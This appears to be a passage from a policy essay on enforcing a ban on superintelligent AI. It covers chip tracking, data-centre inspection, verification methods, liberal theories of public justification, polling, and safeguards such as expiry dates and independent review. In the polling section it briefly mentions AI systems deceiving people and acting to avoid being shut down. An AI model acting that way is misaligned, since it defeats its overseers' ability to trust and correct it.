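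Authorities can use a location check to verify that a chip is still where its owner says it is. The chip exchanges signals with a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far apart they can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km and can't be in Beijing. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, but if legislators extended it to chips in laptops, it would track the people who carry them.

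Controlling chips is less effective if anyone can rent them anonymously. Cloud companies could be required to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, but checking every customer would expose millions of people who only want to store photographs. A law could avoid most of this by requiring identification only from customers who rent enough computing power for the smallest AI training run that needs approval under the draft agreement. That run would take a single H100 chip about 2,700 hours and cost about $8,000 at an illustrative $3 an hour. Someone might still evade the check by splitting the work among ten companies, which would have to compare their customer lists to catch him.

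Inspectors who visit a data centre could compare its chips with the register and check what the chips are doing. Continuous inspection has a precedent in American slaughterhouses, which, as Scher and colleagues point out, may not operate unless a government inspector is present.

Employees may know about violations that inspectors miss. Legal protection for whistleblowers lets a worker report a secret training run without losing her job. Liberals have reason to dislike states that rely on informers, but the law can protect people who report an employer's crime without rewarding those who report a neighbour's opinions.

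Only some of these tools have become law.

| Measure | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Licences to export advanced AI chips | American law, with rules that depend on the destination |
| Location checks on exported chips | Proposed in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California and the European Union, and proposed in a US Senate bill |
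| International register of AI chips | Proposed in the draft agreement |
| International inspection of data centres | Proposed in the draft agreement |

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software for its chips, but customers could choose whether to install it. California's whistleblower law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, so it may not protect a technician who notices such a risk. The commerce department's rule would cover only foreign customers, but a cloud company can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer.

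### What the draft agreement reveals about users

The six articles on verification in the draft agreement of November 2025 differ greatly in how much they could reveal about people who merely use AI.

| Article | What the authorities would receive | What this could reveal about ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| IV, training | Code and data for medium-sized training runs | Medical, banking and other personal records in the data |
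| V, existing chips | The location, type and serial numbers of chips in large clusters | Usually nothing |
| VI, new chips | Records of production, sale and installation | Almost nothing |
| VII, use of chips | Camera images, measurements of power and network traffic, and lists of computing jobs | Little from the measurements, but possibly private messages if inspectors rerun a job |
| IX, research | Interviews, employment records and reports from auditors inside organizations | Little about users, but a lot about researchers |
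| X, hidden activity | Intelligence, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections | Potentially anything an intelligence agency collects |

The article on training could expose the most sensitive records. If a hospital wanted to train a medium-sized system on its patients' scans, it would have to let inspectors see the scans. Scher and colleagues propose logging and supervising this access and forbidding inspectors to take data away. These rules should prevent leaks, but an inspector could still read a patient's file. A legislature could reduce the problem by making the hospital remove names first and letting inspectors see only a random sample.

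Chip registers reveal much less. Countries would update them at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100 or its equivalent, which could include sales to a few private buyers. The draft rejects registering every such sale.

The article on the use of chips leaves the choice of methods to the international technical body. A power meter can show that a building is busy without showing who is using it. Inspectors who rerun a job to check that the company described it honestly may need the customer's files. According to a footnote, the body should see only what it needs and have no access to sensitive user data, but the draft doesn't make this a rule that a user could enforce.

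The article on hidden activity is the hardest for a liberal to accept. It relies on whatever the member countries' intelligence agencies already do, so all the objections to mass surveillance apply to it. Surprise inspections are more limited. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it can't be inspected more than 20 times a year. However, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, presumably including staff such as cleaners.

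A more basic defect is that every surprise inspection under the draft needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one country demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. The AI draft would probably work better on small countries than on the two that matter most, although those two would also have their own intelligence agencies watching each other.

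### Inspecting 100 sites out of 500

Inspectors needn't visit every site. Suppose a country has 500 registered data centres, five of them cheat, and inspectors choose 100 at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(400/500) × (399/499) × (398/498) × (397/497) × (396/496) ≈ 0.33,

so the chance that they visit at least one cheat is about 67%. If they draw a new sample every year and the same five sites keep cheating, the chance rises to 89% after two years and 97% after three. To reach 95% in a single year, they would have to visit 225 sites.

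Random selection also protects honest owners. Inspectors don't need to suspect a site before visiting it, so a visit isn't an accusation, and an official can't use inspections to harass a rival. On average, 99 of the 100 visits would go to honest companies. Arresting 99 innocent people for every guilty one would be shocking, but inspecting an honest data centre takes up only a day or two of somebody's time.

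The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize cheating whenever they visit a site where it happens. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance of catching anyone in the first year falls to 41%. The chance also falls if fewer sites cheat, and is only 20% if just one does. That may deter a company that could lose its licence, but a government might need only one site to build a superintelligence. And if the cheating site isn't among the 500 on the register, inspectors have no chance of choosing it.

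### Checking compliance without seeing everything

Some methods let inspectors check one fact while learning little else. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors keep watch outside each other's former missile factories for up to thirteen years. They weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-rayed them, but didn't enter the factories.

In 2014 the scientists Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning its design.

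1. The owner secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors. Each holds the negative of an image that neutrons would make when they pass through a genuine warhead.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to place behind a warhead known to be genuine and which behind the object in question.
3. Neutrons pass through both and add a positive image to each negative. If the object is genuine, the two cancel out and the inspector sees a blank. If it is a fake, a pattern appears.

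The owner could prepare one negative to match a fake, but he would have to guess where the inspector would put it. He would have an even chance of guessing right each time, so his chance of going undetected for ten rounds would be less than one in 1,000. Researchers have since made the method work on simple metal blocks.

Yonadav Shavit suggested a related check for AI in 2023. During training, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the system's weights, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct them. The company would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would later choose some fingerprints at random, and the part of the training that produced each one would be rerun, perhaps on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match. Inspectors could then learn how large a training run was without taking the weights or reading the data.

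A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables. With the techniques of 2025, training an AI system needs much faster connections than running one does, so slow cables would hinder training while people could still use chatbots. Nobody would have to look at what they typed.

No one has shown that these methods work against a government determined to cheat. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so a fingerprint may fail to match even when the company is honest. A company can also leave some chips out of its records. New techniques might allow training over slower cables. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners defeat remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress in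 the year after that estimate was published.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether a whole surveillance system could work in this spirit, an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees. Some would be mathematical proofs, but others would have to be practical safeguards, because nobody can prove mathematically how officials will behave.

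Most existing surveillance systems were designed with little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among people with different motives, and often have no competitors. Nielsen is hopeful because he thinks correcting these faults could prevent many of the worst abuses. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what designers can do when they put users first. But he admits the design would take extensive work he hasn't done, so it remains a goal for engineers and lawyers, and legislatures can't yet rely on it.

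Even if the mathematics works, a later government could replace a program that detects only forbidden training with one that reports whether the computer's owner has criticized the president. Data centre inspectors are easier to keep to their task, because seals and power meters are hard to turn into tools for monitoring people's opinions.

### Where site inspection fails

Site inspection works best on large sites, which satellites can find by the power lines that feed them. But an H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 16 of them use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as one electric car charging at home, and no electricity company would notice anything odd. Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters on the first day, those with more than 1,000 chips by the tenth, and the smallest within two years, but they wouldn't try to register single chips.

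Their assessment of which methods suit which size of cluster should concern liberals, because as clusters get smaller, inspecting sites gradually turns into investigating people. For large clusters, they find tools such as satellite pictures and supply records useful. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country, they rely more on monitoring the black market and on sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers. The black market is probably large, since they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Barnett adds that such chips may not appear in any sales or financial records.

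People might also train a single system on many clusters connected over the internet, each too small to need monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory that an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data. The first would be another rule about equipment, but the second would mean watching everyone's internet traffic to find a few offenders.

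Governments can hide things more easily than citizens can. Barnett expects some governments to refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, and thinks one that sees a ban coming might stockpile chips. If countries can't agree on a way to monitor chips, they could switch them off and let inspectors confirm this. That would reveal nothing about users, but it would take away the AI services that the draft tries to preserve.

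Research is the hardest case because, as Scher and colleagues accept, a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Inspectors couldn't find such a project by counting chips. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, but Barnett notes that researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate.

Making an engineer explain her ideas to officials is very different from making a company open its server room. She may have no dangerous equipment, and the officials want to know what she is thinking about. A government could start with milder measures that don't require it to question anyone, such as refusing to fund restricted research. If it wants to go further, it has to justify monitoring people, and it can't do that by pointing out that data centres are easy to inspect.

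## Justifying the ban to those who disagree and keeping it limited

An engineer who loses her job to an AI ban may have read the same papers as the legislators who voted for it and still think, perhaps correctly, that the danger is slight. Liberals who demand public justification object if the state uses the threat of prison to coerce her based on a judgment she doesn't share. She may also doubt that the ban will stay as narrow as its supporters promise.

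### Does the science have to be settled?

People can disagree without being ignorant or biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, public reason theorists think the normal working of human reason leads to disagreement even in favourable conditions. Rawls called the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. *Vaccine Passports and Political Legitimacy* includes among them complex evidence and different ways of weighing conflicting considerations. Both are common in the debate about superintelligence.

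Rawls wanted citizens to argue about basic political questions from facts that everyone could accept. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* quotes him as allowing appeals to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". This rules out a ban based on a prophecy. But *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* criticizes him for never explaining when science counts as uncontroversial. If he meant that scientists must broadly agree, nobody may justify a ban by claiming that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because expert estimates differ so much. Nobody may claim that it would be safe either, but the engineer doesn't need to, because the presumption of liberty puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to stop her.

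Supporters of a ban could fall back on the less disputable claim that many experts are worried and nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence. That may well justify some precautions, but whether it justifies a ban depends on how to weigh an unproven danger against the benefits people would lose, and scientists can't settle that for everyone else. An AI researcher knows more than a bus driver about how AI training works, but she has no special authority on how many years of medical progress are worth giving up for safety. *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic* makes a similar point about medical advice, which often depends on value judgments even when it sounds purely technical.

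The covid pandemic was a hard test for these theories because governments restricted people's movements while experts still disagreed about which measures worked. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, asks which expert claims may support such laws. Some claims are easy to exclude, such as Donald Trump's suggestion that sunlight might treat covid if it could get inside the body. But most people can judge claims about infection rates or vaccines only by the credentials of whoever makes them. Reid thinks existing theories either require citizens to defer to experts fairly uncritically or allow almost any factual claim. He also rejects the libertarian view that the state may not coerce anyone until it can justify the facts to everyone, because following it in a pandemic would risk severe harm.

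A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify and keep limited than a lockdown in one respect. Health officials could count deaths every week and tighten or relax a lockdown accordingly, but a legislature can't count the deaths its ban prevented, or tell whether it prevented any.

### Gaus's stricter test

Gaus applied the test to laws themselves. In *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, Lister (2011) explains that Gaus considers a law eligible only if every member of the public has reason to prefer it to having no law on the matter. If one person reasonably thinks the law is worse than having no law, it fails and everyone stays free. If several laws pass the test, a vote or some other reasonable procedure may be used to choose among them.

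Suppose four well-informed citizens consider three AI laws. The first would ban superintelligence, the second would require licences for large training runs, and the third would only make companies report accidents.

| | Engineer | Patient | Teacher | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Reports | Reports | Ban | Licences |
| Second | No law | Licences | Licences | Reports |
| Third | Licences | No law | Reports | Ban |
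| Worst | Ban | Ban | No law | No law |

The ban fails because the engineer and the patient both think it is worse than no law. Licensing fails because the engineer objects to it, although the other three would accept it. Only the duty to report accidents passes the test. Critics say that the test leads to anarchy, because in a country of 340 million, some well-informed person probably prefers no law to almost any restriction. Gaus can reply that an objection counts only if it would survive better information and reasoning, but the engineer's objection might survive both.

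The result also depends on how one groups the laws. Everyone would rather have some criminal law than none, so the engineer can block a ban only if it is judged separately from the rest of the criminal code. Gaus prefers to judge laws separately, which helps her. Lister argues that reasonable people will disagree about how to group laws and how coercive each one is, so they will also disagree about which laws pass.

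In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham argues that the state should follow the correct view of public justification even if some citizens don't believe that a law meets its standard. If citizens also had to agree that a law is publicly justified, hardly any law could survive. But under his view, the engineer must live by somebody else's judgment of what she has reason to accept.

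Lister also asks whether a law should be compared with having no law or with the next mildest law. Suppose an accident frightened the engineer and the patient into preferring a ban to no law, though they still thought licences would be enough. Gaus's test would then let a majority choose the ban. A stricter, incremental test would allow the ban only if everyone had reason to prefer it to licences, which is close to requiring the least restrictive means.

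Lister himself would rather test reasons than laws. Citizens would set aside reasons that some reasonable people can't accept, then decide using the rest, even if they disagreed about how to weigh them. The teacher could appeal to public safety and the patient to medical progress, but nobody could appeal to the belief that only God may create minds. A majority could then ban superintelligence despite the remaining disagreement, but the engineer would have little protection beyond her opponents' commitment to argue only from reasons that all reasonable people can accept.

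### The people left at risk

Gaus treats the absence of a law as the absence of coercion. The teacher has reason to disagree, because the police will arrest her if she cuts the power cable to a data centre to stop a machine she thinks may kill her pupils. Lister notes that the state backs property rights with the threat of force. When it lets the company build, it also makes the teacher put up with what the company builds, so she too can ask for a justification that she has reason to accept.

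A follower of Gaus may answer that the teacher accepts property rights in general, because life without them would be worse, and so has no separate complaint about this data centre. But the engineer also accepts criminal law in general, so if grouping laws together defeats the teacher's objection, it defeats the engineer's too.

The benefits strengthen the teacher's complaint. A signatory of a public call for a ban argues in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains.

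The teacher's complaint still differs somewhat from the engineer's. The state would deliberately imprison the engineer but would only fail to protect the teacher, and most liberals think the first is worse, other things being equal. Other things aren't equal if the teacher faces a one-in-ten chance of death. If the chance is one in a billion, the engineer clearly has the stronger complaint. The two disagree about this probability, so asking both to accept the law produces a deadlock, and somebody has to decide who wins when the evidence is inconclusive.

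### Two opposite burdens of proof

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, organized the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories want the ban to stay at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

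Montana had adopted nearly the opposite rule that spring. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest counts as compelling only if it "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* describes Montana as the first jurisdiction in the world to enact such a right.

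If nobody can tell whether superintelligence is dangerous, the two rules have opposite results.

| | It is in fact dangerous | It is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| The Statement | The ban continues and may save everyone | The ban continues and people lose the benefits |
| Montana's rule | People may build it, perhaps fatally | People may build it and enjoy the benefits |

Each rule also makes the evidence it requires hard to get. The most direct evidence that people can control a superintelligence would come from building one, which the Statement's signatories want to forbid, so a consensus would have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. The signatories don't say how broad the consensus must be. If 90% of researchers aren't enough, a small group of sceptics could keep the ban in place forever. The two conditions are also only minimum requirements, since nobody promised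 to lift the ban once they were met.

Under Montana's rule, a state would find it easiest to demonstrate the need for a ban after a disaster. A court would surely call preventing human extinction a compelling interest. But the state would find it hard to demonstrate that only a ban would work when nobody has seen a superintelligence and legislatures have barely tried milder measures such as resident inspectors.

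Montana's right to compute binds only the state and local governments and leaves federal law alone. The act protects computing for "lawful purposes", so if Montana made it a crime to train a superintelligence, a prosecutor could argue that the purpose was no longer lawful and the act did not apply. A court would probably reject this argument, since otherwise the act would protect nothing that the state chose to forbid. The act allows restrictions that serve compelling interests. Its open-ended list of these includes preventing harm from deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, whereas an earlier draft would have allowed only interests in "public health or safety".

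Montana's rule seems better for ordinary computing, because a legislature that wrongly leaves a program legal can usually correct the mistake the following year. It couldn't correct the mistake of letting somebody build a machine that kills everyone, so a country could apply Montana's rule to laptops and office servers and the Statement's rule to the few largest training runs. This compromise would last only as long as dangerous training needed far more chips than ordinary business did.

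### What the public thinks

Along with the Statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll by Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers thought it might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. When asked how it should be developed, they answered as follows.

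| Superhuman AI should be developed | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |
| Other answers, or not sure | 20% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines the first two rows to report that 64% want no superhuman AI at all, or none until there is "scientific agreement" that it is safe. The answer people chose mentioned confirmation, but not scientists or consensus. The 30% who said "never" presumably wouldn't want to lift a ban even if every scientist agreed. The poll shows less support for the Statement's exact rule than the 64% figure suggests. The result is still unfavorable to the AI companies, because only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.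 Quinnipiac University (2026), which has no connection with the Statement, also found Americans more concerned than excited about AI.

Some of these opinions don't look very firm. People could support several approaches. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, but regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

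Public justification theorists would be most interested in whether people would accept a ban if they knew more. Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never or only after its safety is confirmed, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so those who already feared AI may have scored higher because of that fear. Even among high scorers, 13% wanted development to continue under normal business conditions or faster.

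Majority support wouldn't satisfy Gaus. He let people support a law for different reasons, so he would have welcomed the variety among the Statement's signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that they also include five Nobel laureates. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. But the ban would still have to be justified to the well-informed engineer, who hasn't signed.

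### The case for each default

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, defends its burden of proof in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. By contrast, he writes, leading AI scientists today say that nobody has a technical means in sight of controlling a system more intelligent than humans. He thinks Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to join.

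It seems reasonable to ask AI companies for a calculation like the one the bomb's designers made. But those designers could use well-established physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent machines, so the companies may be unable to meet this standard for decades. Browne would presumably say they should wait. His opponents can answer that he relies on the scientists who are alarmed, and that other scientists are not.

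The case for the other default is partly about liberty and partly about foreign competition. Montana's legislators tied the right to compute to the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution, because people now write, publish and do business with computers. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objects that a halt by the United States alone would empower bureaucrats and "hand an enormous advantage to China". It points out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has announced superintelligence plans worth over $53 billion.

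Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and answer it with a mathematical model. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. If their governments consider a catastrophe only moderately bad, both race. If they consider it bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each may prefer to pause if it can trust the other to pause too, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it.

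So racing isn't always in a country's interest. But this result depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, and the model leaves out the liberty that the countries' own citizens would lose under a pause. A government could conclude that a ban is in its interest and still be unable to justify it to the engineer.

### A chemical weapon on a doorknob

The engineer may accept the ban as its supporters describe it and still worry that it will expand. Even a ban that almost everyone supports can expand, as the American law against chemical weapons did.

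In 2006 Carol Anne Bond learned that her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. According to The Washington Post, Bond bought toxic chemicals, some of them online, and tried 24 times to poison Haynes by putting them on her doorknob, car and mailbox. Haynes burned her fingers once and, according to Wiggin and Dana, rinsed them with water. Local prosecutors brought no charges and suggested that Haynes call federal officials. Because Bond had used a mailbox, postal inspectors investigated, set up surveillance and identified Bond.

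Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which sets the rules for inspecting chemical plants, also forbids people to possess or use toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes. Poisoning a friend isn't a peaceful purpose, though Congress had chemical warfare in mind. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and Chemistry World reports that the court sentenced her to six years in prison.

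In June 2014 the Supreme Court threw out Bond's chemical weapons conviction in *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice Roberts began his opinion with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas and found nothing comparable in Haynes's burned fingers. He wrote that on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. He didn't believe Congress had meant to "reach into the kitchen cupboard", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*.

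All nine justices ruled for Bond, but the ruling offers limited reassurance. Three of them thought the act covered her conduct and voted for her only because they considered that coverage unconstitutional. The ruling also came six years after a court had sentenced her to six years in prison. Bond had tried to hurt somebody, yet a student who trained a forbidden AI system out of curiosity might get less sympathy from a frightened public.

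The drafters had good reason to write broadly, since a list of forbidden chemicals would have missed new ones. They exempted peaceful purposes to protect honest users, but this also turned every malicious use of a cleaning product into a possible weapons offence. A narrow definition avoids this problem, but people will work just outside it. If training is illegal above 10²⁴ operations, companies will train many systems with slightly fewer and look for ways to combine them. Legislators could keep a broad definition for inspections and fines, but allow prison sentences only if prosecutors prove that the defendant knew how large and dangerous the project was. That requirement would have helped the student more than Bond, who knew what she was doing.

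### Who escapes the ban and who profits from it

Governments often exempt themselves from the rules they impose on others. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a state banned private superintelligence but let its army build one, citizens would lose some liberty without becoming much safer, because a system that escapes human control is just as dangerous whether a company or an army owns it.

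A legislature can impose the same duties on the state as on everyone else. This safeguard is hard to enforce, because prosecutors work for the government they would have to charge, and officials can classify the evidence. The law could let citizens sue and could extend whistleblower protection to soldiers and civil servants, but judges tend to defer when a government says a case would reveal military secrets. Foreign inspectors would be harder to deter, but they would need the government's permission to enter.

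Companies may also want a ban to last because it protects them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described this as an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and the bootleggers wanted the same law because they sold more whiskey then. Politicians could defend the law with the Baptists' moral arguments while taking money from the bootleggers.

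The draft agreement on superintelligence could give some AI companies a financial motive to prolong the ban. It would let the companies that own today's best models keep selling them while stopping anyone from training new rivals. Dozens of models were already above its limit, so no single company would have a monopoly, but all the owners would gain from keeping newcomers out. They could pay for lobbyists and studies to argue that the danger had not passed. A special tax on the extra profits would weaken this motive, although those profits would be hard to measure.

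People who support a ban on moral grounds can be right even if others support it for profit. Companies that expect to get rich from superintelligence will lobby against it, probably with more money. Legislators should look at who pays for the evidence on both sides.

### Expiry dates

Governments can find it convenient to keep emergency powers after the emergency. During the First World War, Britain made pubs close in the afternoon to keep munitions workers sober, and English pubs couldn't open all day on weekdays until 1988. Parliament introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, at the start of the Second World War. The law was to lapse when the government declared the emergency over, which it still hadn't done five years after the fighting stopped. In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding and asked to see his card. Willcock refused and lost in court, but the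 judges criticized the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

The Statement's ban would have a similar weakness. It would end only after somebody determined that scientists had reached a consensus and that the public agreed, and the signatories don't say who would decide this. An official who would lose power when the ban ended may keep judging the consensus too narrow.

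A fixed expiry date would avoid this problem, but expiry dates worked only partly for the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were to expire at the end of 2005. Congress granted a short extension, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, and the government secretly used one of them to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015, after newspapers revealed it, and let both powers lapse in 2020. An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to change their minds, but they may vote for another extension.

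Like a ban on mirror bacteria, a ban on superintelligence could expire while the danger remains. Suppose a ban lasts five years at a time and has a 90% chance of renewal at each vote. It must be renewed five times to last thirty years, and the chance of that is only 59%. A dispute about the budget could block a renewal, and if superintelligence were still dangerous then, humanity could die as a result.

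A legislature could reduce this problem by keeping the ban on training a superintelligence in force until repealed, but letting the powers to search homes or restrict research expire every few years unless renewed. If legislators forgot to vote, the ban would survive, and inspectors could still visit large data centres. However, somebody might train a dangerous system on hidden chips after the search powers had lapsed.

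### Independent review

Regular review is meant to identify bans that are no longer justified, but it achieves little if nobody carries it out or acts on the result. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the US Congress to consider every six months whether each national emergency should end. Congress ignored this duty for decades. An emergency that President Carter declared in 1979, when Iran took American diplomats hostage, was still in force in 2025. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency over the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution.

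Reviewers of an AI ban would need some power of their own, such as the ability to suspend an enforcement measure until the legislature votes on it. They would also need access to secret evidence, but they would have to get it from the agency they were reviewing, which could overwhelm them with alarming reports and leave out the reassuring ones. If the government appoints the reviewers, it can choose people who already agree with it.

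A long ban on research would also make good reviewers scarce. Twenty years after it began, most people who had trained a large AI system would have retired or moved to other work. Most of the remaining experts would work for the enforcement agency, and their jobs would depend on the ban. A state could keep some independent experts by paying university researchers to study the safety of older systems and letting them publish whatever they found, including evidence that the ban was unnecessary.
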